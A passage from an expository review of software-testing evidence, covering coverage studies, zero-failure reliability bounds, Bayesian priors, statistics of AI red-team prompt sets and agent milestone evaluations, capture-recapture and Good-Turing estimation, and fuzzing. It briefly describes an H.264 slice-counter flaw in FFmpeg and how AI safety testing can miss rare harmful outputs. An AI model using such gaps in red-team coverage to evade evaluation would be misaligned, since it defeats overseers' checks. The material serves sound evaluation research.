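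They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. When they ignored the number of tests, τ between coverage and the share of all mutants killed was between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, τ always fell. For the document library, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the suites and the type of coverage. For the date library, it fell to about zero.

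They also scored each suite only on mutants in the lines it had run, which measures how well it checks the code it reaches. The correlation between coverage and this score was generally low among suites of the same size. For the database, it was −0.35 even when they ignored size, because the suites with more coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but checked little of it.

Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but makes a poor target. How bad their result is for coverage depends partly on how the correlation is labelled. Inozemtseva and Holmes call any τ below 0.4 "low", while Groce and colleagues call 0.3 "moderate" and think it would be enough to justify using coverage. If two suites are compared when τ is 0.3, the one with more coverage is about twice as likely to be the better suite as the worse one.

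They also found that statement coverage, branch coverage and a close relative of MC/DC ranked the suites almost identically, and suggested that the aviation rule may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data can't show whether that is true, because the rule concerns suites that reach 100%, and even the programs' complete suites reached only 9% to 70% on the MC/DC-like measure. Some of the earlier studies they review found that coverage became informative only near the top of its range.

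Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, argue that researchers should not hold suite size fixed when they study whether coverage improves fault detection. Programmers, they say, write a test when they see an uncovered branch, rather than aiming for a hundred tests or picking tests at random from a pool. The new test makes the suite both larger and better. Coverage improves the suite by prompting that extra test, so comparing suites of equal size removes the effect that the researcher wants to measure. If size completely determined coverage, suites of equal size would all have the same coverage, and researchers could not correlate coverage with fault detection.

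Chen and colleagues also identify a statistical trap in studies that ask whether suites detect one particular fault. Since the answer is only yes or no, its correlation with a coverage or mutation score can't reach 1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the maximum is

e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))

where p is the share of suites that detect the fault and z is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area above it. For p = 0.5 the maximum is about 0.8, and for p = 0.9 it is 0.58. One fault in the JavaScript compiler had 23 tests that exposed it, in a pool of 6,068. A random tenth of the pool includes at least one of them 91% of the time, so even a perfect measure would reach a correlation of only 0.56, and a careless reader would call that moderate. This undermines some later studies of real faults that held size fixed. It doesn't apply directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who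 compared coverage with a share of mutants and not with a yes or no.

Chen and colleagues then compared methods of choosing tests, using 231 real faults. They went through the developers' tests in random order, kept each one that covered something new, and checked how often the growing suite caught the fault. Tests chosen this way did better than the same number chosen at random, so the benefit of coverage doesn't come only from having more tests. They also did at least as well as tests chosen to kill mutants, until nothing was left to cover. After that, the best strategy was to switch to choosing tests by the mutants they killed, much as Google does. When the researchers cut suites down, most of those that still killed the same mutants could still catch the fault, but suites that kept only their coverage lost much of their ability to catch it.

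In this experiment, somebody had already written a test that caught each fault, and the method only had to select it. The results are weaker evidence of whether an uncovered line would lead a programmer to think of that test. The earlier study still holds as a warning about coverage targets. Two suites with the same number of tests can differ in coverage without differing much in the faults they catch, and a team can raise its coverage with tests that check almost nothing.

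Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, compared different projects instead of many suites for the same program, because a programmer usually has one suite and wants to know if it is good enough. The researchers started with 1,254 Java projects from the code-hosting site GitHub, of which only 729 had any tests, and ended with about 230 that they could build and measure.

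Statement coverage predicted the mutation score better than branch or path coverage did. It explained a reported 94% of the variation (R² = 0.94) for suites that came with the projects and 72% for automatically generated suites. The 94% overstates the fit, because the fitted line was forced through zero, which tends to inflate R². Kendall's τ, which doesn't depend on the line, was still high, at 0.82 for the projects' own suites and 0.54 for the generated ones.

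These results are compatible with those of Inozemtseva and Holmes. Projects range from almost untested to thoroughly tested, and coverage separates them well, whereas random suites of equal size from one program differ much less. But statement coverage and the mutation score are bound to rise together to some extent, because a test can't kill a mutant in a line it never runs, and tools spread mutants fairly evenly over the lines. Groce and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the GitHub study, warn that real faults may be spread less evenly, and that coverage may predict them less well.

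*Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness* (Kochhar, Thung and Lo, 2015) used 159 real bugs from two large Java systems instead of mutants, with generated suites of about seven to 4,000 tests. Statement coverage correlated with catching the bug at 0.57 in one system and 0.77 in the other. The study didn't separate the effect of coverage from that of suite size, and in the first system the number of tests was the better predictor, at 0.70. There is therefore good evidence that a suite with very low coverage is weak, but much less evidence that raising a particular suite's coverage from 80% to 90% would make it better.

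### A line run five million times

A line counts as covered after its first execution, however many times it runs afterwards. Anthropic's April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives an extreme example. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to encode and decode video. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the relevant line five million times without catching the flaw. The announcement doesn't explain where that number came from.

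Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the flaw in how FFmpeg decodes H.264 video. Each frame in this format consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to, and writes 65,535 in positions that belong to no slice. It numbers the slices with a counter that has no upper limit. Real video has only a few slices per frame, so the counter never reaches 65,535. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position next to it for part of the same slice, writes outside the memory it should use, and crashes.

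The tools that had missed this were fuzzers, which feed a program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. They would have detected the crash if one of their files had caused it. The fault depends on the value of a number, not on which line or branch runs. Ordinary video already makes the faulty comparison come out both true and false, so full branch coverage wouldn't have helped either.

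The model could read the source code, identify a possible bug and then run the program to check it, which is close to Dijkstra's advice that testers must look inside the mechanism. Several hundred runs over FFmpeg's code cost about $10,000 and found this flaw and several others. This flaw was not critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

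### Why the idea transfers badly to neural networks

In ordinary software, different behaviours tend to depend on different lines of code, so a line that the tests never run suggests an untested behaviour. But a neural network puts nearly every input through the same code, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers. A single harmless prompt can therefore execute almost all the code that runs a language model without showing how the model answers other prompts.

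In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a substitute for line coverage, in a paper on a testing tool called DeepXplore. A neuron is one of a neural network's small computing units, and it counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. The comparison with lines of code is weak because one neuron can contribute to many unrelated behaviours and can be active in both right and wrong answers. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated inputs to raise neuron coverage in image classifiers and found that the resulting suites exposed fewer defects and contained images that were less natural.

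For a language model, it makes more sense to list the behaviours that matter and count how many an evaluation checks. The list might contain topics, tasks or the developer's own rules. Before the GPT-4o release, such a count would have shown OpenAI that no evaluation tested its rule against sycophancy.

A count of this kind has the same weakness as code coverage. The rule about flattery would count as tested after one easy prompt, much as a line in FFmpeg counts as covered after one ordinary video runs it, and a behaviour that nobody thought to list can't appear as a gap. OpenAI's 2026 method of replaying past conversations with a new model doesn't need a list. Its prompts come from real conversations, in roughly the proportions in which people ask them, so the researchers can estimate how often a behaviour occurs and not just whether someone has tested for it.

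## The view that failure-free tests put a ceiling on the failure rate

Reliability engineers treat tests as a random sample of a system's use, as OpenAI did when it replayed past conversations with a new model. If some tests fail, the engineers can estimate how often the system will fail. If every test passes, they can still set an upper limit on the failure rate, because a system that failed often would probably have failed at least once during the tests.

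A failure rate describes a program together with its operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Software doesn't wear out, and a program that fails on some input will normally fail on it every time. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, attributes the uncertainty to the inputs, since nobody knows when the next one that triggers a fault will arrive. If a shop's reporting software passes `mean` an empty list in one call out of 500, the function's failure rate there is 0.2%. In a shop that takes orders every day, the same function may never fail.

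### The zero-failure bound

If a program fails on a share p of its uses, one randomly chosen test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, 100 tests all pass 37% of the time, and 299 tests all pass just under 5% of the time.

To turn this into a limit, the tester decides how small a chance of being fooled is acceptable, usually 5%, and finds the failure rate at which a clean run would be exactly that unlikely:

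(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence it is about 4.6/n.

If a tester runs `mean` on 3,000 lists drawn at random from real use and finds no error, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0998%, or about one in a thousand. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't show that.

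The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many uses. If the true failure rate is above the limit, fewer than 5% of such test runs will have no failures. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this program's failure rate is below 0.1%, though people often read it that way.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, extends the calculation to runs with failures. For a single failure, the tester finds the rate at which a run would contain one failure or none only 5% of the time:

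(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

This gives about 4.7/n, so one failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. The interval combines all failures into one rate. Estimating the chance of a kind of failure not yet seen takes a different method, Good–Turing estimation.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 lists are slight variations on 30 lists, they may count for little more than 30. It also assumes that the tester drew the lists from the operational profile, so made-up lists don't qualify, however many there are. The verdicts must be correct too, since a test that checks only for crashes puts a ceiling only on the crash rate. Finally, the program must stay the same throughout.

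Choosing what counts as one trial can make independence more plausible. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) applies the exact bound to a language model that reads long series of events. Each trial is a text of 262,140 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) containing about 43,700 events, and the model passes only if it reads all of them correctly. With no failures in 299 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is just under 1%. One failure would raise it to about 1.6%, and a tester who wants to allow one failure and still stay below 1% needs 473 trials. Mistakes within a text may be connected, so the researchers base the bound on the 299 separately generated texts, not on the 13 million events in them.

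Engineers have used this method on the software that must shut down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, when something goes wrong. The system has about 100,000 lines of code, and the station's designers originally wanted it to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. By Littlewood's figures, showing that with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, while showing one in 1,000 takes about 4,600. The tests available when experts first judged the system did not represent real demands, so the experts had to weigh the results informally alongside other evidence. They accepted only the weaker claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, which turned out to be enough once engineers had re-examined the safety of the whole plant. Statistical testing later confirmed that figure with high confidence.

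### What the tester believed beforehand

Most people want to know how likely it is, after the tests, that the failure rate is low. The confidence limit isn't that probability. Calculating it with Bayes' theorem requires a prior, meaning the probabilities that someone would have given to different failure rates before seeing any results.

Suppose a program fails either once in 1,000 uses or once in 100,000, and no other rate is possible. It would pass 3,000 tests in a row about 5% of the time at the higher rate and about 97% of the time at the lower rate. After seeing 3,000 passes, someone who started at even odds should give the higher rate a probability of about 5%. Someone who started 90% sure of the higher rate, perhaps because the same team's last program was poor, should still give it 32% after the same result, and someone who started at 10% should give it 0.6%.

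A common choice is to treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing. Under that assumption, 3,000 tests without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, so the usual misreading of the confidence limit gives the correct probability in this case.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out the same problem for software that runs continuously. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer started with no preference among failure rates, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

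t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀ this is one half. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and only about a 0.1% chance of lasting a million.

An observer who trusts the developers can start with a more favourable prior, but it has to be very favourable to support a much stronger conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program had a 50% chance of running for a million hours. One prior that leads to this conclusion gives the program a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test begins. The test raises that only to 50%, so almost all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

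Because the prior matters so much, some researchers look for the most cautious conclusion that any reasonable prior allows. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider a collection of priors and calculate the lowest probability, under any of them, that the software will keep working.

If the tests may not be independent, then in the worst case passing more of them may add little confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a mistake in the program that generates the tests, so that it never produces an input on which the system fails. More passes can't rule out such a mistake, so the assessor needs other evidence. It helps if the system may have no faults at all, because a faultless system would pass any number of tests, and confidence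 can keep growing as the run of passes gets longer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works out when doubts about independence most reduce confidence in the system. A cautious assessor supposes that the tests are linked in a way that makes a run without failures likely if the system is bad and unlikely if it is good.

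### One failure in a billion

The best-known criticism of the method concerns software on which lives depend. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers systems whose probability of failure must be as low as 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, over a flight of one to ten hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day for 30 years accumulates about 110 million hours. Even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one such failure in that time is about 10%, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

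Butler and Finelli calculated how long a tester would have to wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that just meets a requirement of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours:

| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies. The rule of three makes the test longer still, because a limit at 95% confidence requires a failure-free run three times as long as the average wait for a failure. Even with 10,000 copies, that would take about 340 years.

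Reliability growth models fit a trend to the failures found and fixed during development and extrapolate it to the current version, so the tester doesn't need a long run without failures. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages of debugging. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures to estimate when the probability would reach the required level.

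A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so it needs a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted line, the program would reach that rate once programmers had removed 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a system that handles one input a minute, with tests running 1,000 times faster than real time, it would take between 19 and 66 years. All these figures assume that the straight line continues far beyond the observed data.

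Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures in 6,380 seconds of running, a growth model estimated the average time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures in 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Almost twelve times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and each later repair removes a rarer one. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running.

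Littlewood thinks another objection to growth models is more serious for safety-critical software, because it applies even when the requirement is modest. A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly much worse than the old one, and the earlier trend contains no information about it. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free tests since the last change. A team that updates its software every week can therefore never accumulate more than a week of evidence this way.

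Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of running several separately written versions and letting them vote, because no feasible test could show that the versions fail independently. They concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that "no solution exists, at present" for the highest requirements, but they questioned those requirements instead of abandoning statistical methods. An engineer can sometimes design the wider system to depend less on its software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant also needed separate safety equipment.

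### Faster tests and other evidence

A low ceiling on the failure rate is easier to establish for software that handles separate requests and can run faster than real time. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports an experiment at the British defence ministry's laboratory on a control algorithm then in use. An ordinary computer ran and checked 320 tests per second on each processor core. Establishing a limit of one failure in a million, at 99% confidence, takes 4.61 million tests without a failure, which a 32-core machine could finish in under eight minutes. For software that runs continuously, the equivalent is 4.61 million hours of operation, which Ashmore doubts anyone could complete.

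In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their argument and agreed that faster computers had moved the limits. But they added that once a tester can run millions of tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment is faithful and whether the oracle recognises a wrong answer. For example, running ten times as many tests can't remove a 1% chance that the oracle would miss the failures. They denied having set a universal limit, although other writers had credited them with figures like one in 10,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect.

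Littlewood and Strigini said that if they had to rewrite the original paper, the main change would probably be more emphasis on confidence, meaning how sure anyone can be of a claimed failure rate when the assumptions and evidence behind it may be wrong. Engineers should therefore also ask how likely it is that a program contains no faults at all, which they call its "probability of perfection". Careful design, code review and proof all aim to avoid or remove faults. They are evidence that the program may be perfect, but it is hard to see how they could show that it fails once in 100,000 uses rather than once in 10,000.

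Littlewood had shown how an engineer might use such a probability. At Sizewell B, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the software. Suppose tests support a failure rate of one in 10,000 for a complex main system, and analysis supports a 99% probability that a simple backup is perfect. A cautious engineer would assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The two then fail together with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million, provided that the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect. The combined system would be hard to test to that level, but each claim is modest enough to support separately.

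Proof can also reduce the number of tests directly. Sampling alone takes about three billion clean tests to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), if a proof covers every input except a group that makes up a share w of real use, the number of tests needed is multiplied by w. With a proof that covers 99.9% of use, three million clean tests on the remaining 0.1% are enough. At this level, though, the result depends almost entirely on the proof being right. Even a one-in-a-million chance that a false assumption has left the proved part with frequent failures is a far larger risk than the one measured by the tests.

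### Whether to use such numbers at all

Some safety engineers reject failure rates for software altogether. DO-178C, the successor to the aviation standard that requires MC/DC, prescribes how to develop and check software but gives no guidance on estimating failure rates, because its writers found no method they trusted. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) defends that position and argues that the probability of failure is seldom constant from one run to the next.

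One of their examples is a program with a counter that goes back to zero after 65,535 and then causes a wrong answer. A tester who stops after 65,535 runs has seen no failures, but the next run is certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for almost four years, or 35,040 hours, before it fails. They add that running a million copies for an hour each provides no evidence about the second hour.

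In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply that such examples show misuse of the method. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, the tester must sample the dates on which people will use it. They accept that the simple model doesn't suit every system, but think it suits a reactor's protection system, where a year may pass between demands. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) likewise argues that the examples don't meet the model's conditions of independent trials and a constant probability of failure.

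The replies succeed in defending the mathematics, but they don't fully answer the practical objection. A tester can sample dates only after realising that the date matters, and Daniels and Tudor stress how hard it is to find every part of its surroundings that a program depends on. The flaw in FFmpeg, where a counter reached 65,535, is a real case much like their first example. Random tests based on ordinary video could have supported a very low failure rate, which would have been correct for people watching ordinary video but useless against an attacker, who picks the one input that fails.

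Daniels and Tudor's alternative has a similar weakness. They point to nearly 30 years of good service by aircraft software developed under the standard, which Littlewood and Strigini say is itself a statistical argument without the calculation. Not estimating the software's failure rate can also distort other decisions. Ashmore describes safety analyses in which engineers give software an absurdly low failure rate, such as 10⁻³¹, because they have no better figure. As a result, they focus on the mechanical parts, even if the software is the weaker component.

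### Clean results in AI red teaming

The same arithmetic applies when developers test AI systems for rare harmful behaviour. In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, often with a fixed set of hostile prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure bound to these prompt sets. Kaur works at the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company.

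AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, and a model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts would have a 73% chance of passing the whole set. To reduce that chance to 5%, a tester would need 2,995 prompts, more than the 2,100 in the largest of the eight sets that Kaur examined.

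Kaur is partly defending such tests against people who call them worthless. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful answers, p and half of p. The weight of a result depends on how much more likely it is under one rate than the other. If p is 0.1% and the test has 520 prompts, a result with no harmful answers is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, and a result with one harmful answer is 1.54 times as likely. Someone who began at even odds would give the higher rate a probability of 44% after no harmful answers and 61% after one, so a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

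For larger values of p the order reverses. With 520 prompts, a clean result and one observed failure carry equal weight at p = 0.13%, and above that the clean result carries more. Doubling the number of prompts roughly halves this crossing point.

At p = 1%, a tester should expect about five harmful answers in 520 prompts under the higher rate, and between two and three under the lower one. A single harmful answer is fewer than either, so it also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean result does. Kaur notes that one failure starts to favour the lower rate when p reaches about 0.27%. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure pointing the other way only when p is between 0.13% and 0.27%. If the question is whether a model can produce some dangerous output at all, one output that testers can reproduce nearly settles it, while 520 refusals are very weak evidence that the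 model can't.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially considers failure rates of p and p/2 equally likely. To justify release, a clean result must then be 100 times as likely under p/2 as under p. By Kaur's calculation, that takes 915 prompts if p is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds of p against p/2 when p is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger sets of prompts and look for other kinds of evidence.

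All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, but such sets often contain many variations on a few templates. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

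Reports may also leave it unclear what the tester counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude 2 reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but the company didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can therefore work out a limit on the failure rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is the rate users would encounter.

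Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, an expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure at p = 0.1%. The campaign counts as one trial even if the expert sent a hundred messages, because each message depended on the answers to earlier ones. A real tester would have to measure both percentages. The first requires trying the same method on a model known to be unsafe, which Kaur finds developers almost never report doing. It is even harder to estimate how often the method succeeds against a safe model.

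### When failed attempts leave progress behind

An AI agent may try a dangerous task many times, so a limit on its chance of success in one attempt doesn't settle how likely it is to succeed eventually. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the chance of eventual success depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a published evaluation of two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. Complete successes at long tasks are rare, so the original testers had divided one task into four milestones. They ran the model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each milestone, and all 40 runs failed. Yanambaka Venkata's team asked how many attempts, each a try at one milestone, an agent could make in real use before these results no longer supported, at 97.5% confidence, a claim that its chance of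 completing the task was at most 1%.

If the agent has to start over after every failure, the 40 failed runs support a budget of 169 attempts, or 185 when a computer calculates it more exactly. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, they support only 10 attempts.

The reason is easiest to see if all four milestones are equally hard. Forty failures in a row are then consistent with a success rate of up to 8.8% per attempt, because at that rate the chance of 40 straight failures is (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰, or about 2.5%. An agent that has to start again after each failure needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. Such a run could begin at 166 places within 169 attempts, so the total chance is at most about 166 in 16,600, or 1%.

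An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. At the same 8.8% success rate, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. In 169 attempts it would be more than 99.9%, compared with about 1% for an agent that doesn't keep its progress but has the same evaluation result and the same ability at each milestone.

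Both budgets depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the evaluation doesn't test. Under this assumption, the success rate measured from a prepared state is at least as high as the agent's chance of passing that milestone in real use, whatever has happened before. The assumption could fail if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the states it reaches by itself are easier to continue from than the prepared ones. The calculation also assumes that no shortcut lets the agent skip a milestone.

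The assumption of independence would also fail if the successes shared a cause. Suppose that in 8.8% of cases the agent has the right tool and passes every milestone, and that without it, the agent passes none. Separate tests of each milestone would still show an average success rate of 8.8%. But the chance of passing all four in a row would also be 8.8%, more than a thousand times the one in 16,600 calculated for independent attempts.

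## The view that seen failures predict unseen ones

A zero-failure bound depends only on how many tests passed. When testers do find faults, the overlap between their findings is further evidence of how many remain. Suppose 40 people try a new program. It probably has many more faults if each person reports a different one, but few others if they all report the same three. Statisticians have several methods for quantifying this, and some software engineers think these methods are the best available guide to what testing has missed.

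### Two reviewers with overlapping lists

Suppose two reviewers read the same program without consulting each other. The first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. So the second reviewer found half of the faults the first had found. If the second reviewer also found about half of all the faults in the program, the total is about 30. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain unfound.

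The general formula is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of faults on both. A common correction for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 29.5 here. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark them, let them go, and count the marked animals in the next catch.

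Stephen Eick and colleagues brought the method to software reviews, treating each inspector's list of defects as one catch. They applied it to 13 review sessions, but *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that nobody could check the estimates because the true number of defects was unknown.

The estimate is too low when some faults are hard for both reviewers to find. Suppose a program has 20 easy faults, which each reviewer finds 80% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. Each reviewer will find about 20 faults, and about 14 will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 29, of which the reviewers have found about 26. That leaves an estimated 3 faults, when about 14 actually remain. The estimate is too high if the reviewers divide up the work, with one looking for security holes and the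 other for wrong calculations, because their lists then overlap less than they would by chance.

More elaborate models are meant to allow for differences in how easy bugs are to find and how skilled testers are. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts these models into four types, according to which of these differences they include. Such models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for a suitable estimate at four inspectors.

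Two reviewers produce three counts: faults that only the first found, faults that only the second found, and faults that both found. The simple model has three unknowns, the total number of faults and each reviewer's success rate, so it fits any result perfectly and the counts can't test it. With more reviewers, a statistician can check some of the assumptions, but the estimated total always depends on an assumption that the data can't test, as Theodoro (2026) points out in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*.

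Theodoro used the method to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of its logs. In simulations where three logs lost records independently, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. Theodoro then increased the losses by a fifth for actions that one of the logs could never record. The interval now contained the true number only 19% of the time but was barely wider, so an auditor would have had no warning.

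### Good–Turing estimation

A developer can't tell from the number of remaining faults how often users will run into them. Ten faults in an obscure menu may matter less than one on the login page. Another method estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds of event not yet observed. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

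Suppose a company records 1,000 randomly chosen sessions with a new app. In 960 of them nothing goes wrong, and the other 40 each end in a crash. One kind of crash occurs 20 times, another 10 times, a third 5 times, and five further kinds occur once each. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations:

s/n = 5/1,000 = 0.5%

This means that about one session in 200 should end in a kind of crash that the company has not seen before.

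To see why, imagine removing one of the 1,000 sessions at random. The chance that it contains a crash absent from the other 999 is exactly 5 in 1,000, because only five crashes occurred just once. The sessions are in random order, so the last one is no different from one picked at random. The 0.5% figure therefore estimates how likely the last session was to produce a new crash, and the next session is almost equally likely to produce one.

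The same argument in symbols shows that the estimate is slightly too high on average. If a kind of event has probability p, the chance of seeing it exactly once in n observations is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the average estimate. The chance of missing the kind altogether is (1 − p)ⁿ, and it then contributes p to the missing mass:

average estimate = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

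average missing mass = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ

Each term in the second sum has an extra factor of 1 − p, which makes it a little smaller. For rare kinds the difference is negligible.

The calculation needs the 960 sessions without a crash. If the company had kept only its 40 crash reports, the same formula would give 5/40, or 12.5%. That is a correct estimate of a different quantity, the chance that the next crash will be of a new kind.

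### Fuzzing as the discovery of species

Good–Turing estimation has a problem when a program rarely fails. If a fuzzer has fed a program millions of generated files without causing a crash, no kind of crash has occurred exactly once, so the estimated probability of a new kind is zero. *STADS* (software testing as discovery of species; Böhme, 2018) avoids this problem by counting something more common than crashes.

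In this framework, each generated input is like an animal caught in a forest, and the tester decides what counts as a species. In Böhme's main example, an input's species is the path it takes through the program, together with whether the program crashes. The fuzzer groups very similar paths together. If no input has crashed the program so far, the first input that does will belong to a new species. The probability that the next input causes a crash therefore can't be higher than the probability that it belongs to a new species. Böhme calls this upper limit the residual risk, and testers can estimate it with the Good–Turing method.

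He ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimate was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and only 95 such paths, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in ten million. At the fuzzer's speed, that meant finding a new path about every 15 minutes.

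Böhme's estimate is a much weaker limit on crashes than the zero-failure bound. After 24 hours, the estimate was 95/n for n inputs, more than 30 times the zero-failure bound, which would be 3/n. The estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows how much new behaviour the fuzzer is still reaching.

Either figure applies only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate, in the proportions it generates them, and only to errors that the tester's tools can detect. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the residual risk as the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, provided that the attacker has no more resources than the assessor and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. That probability doesn't cover attackers like the model that found the flaw in FFmpeg by reading its source code.

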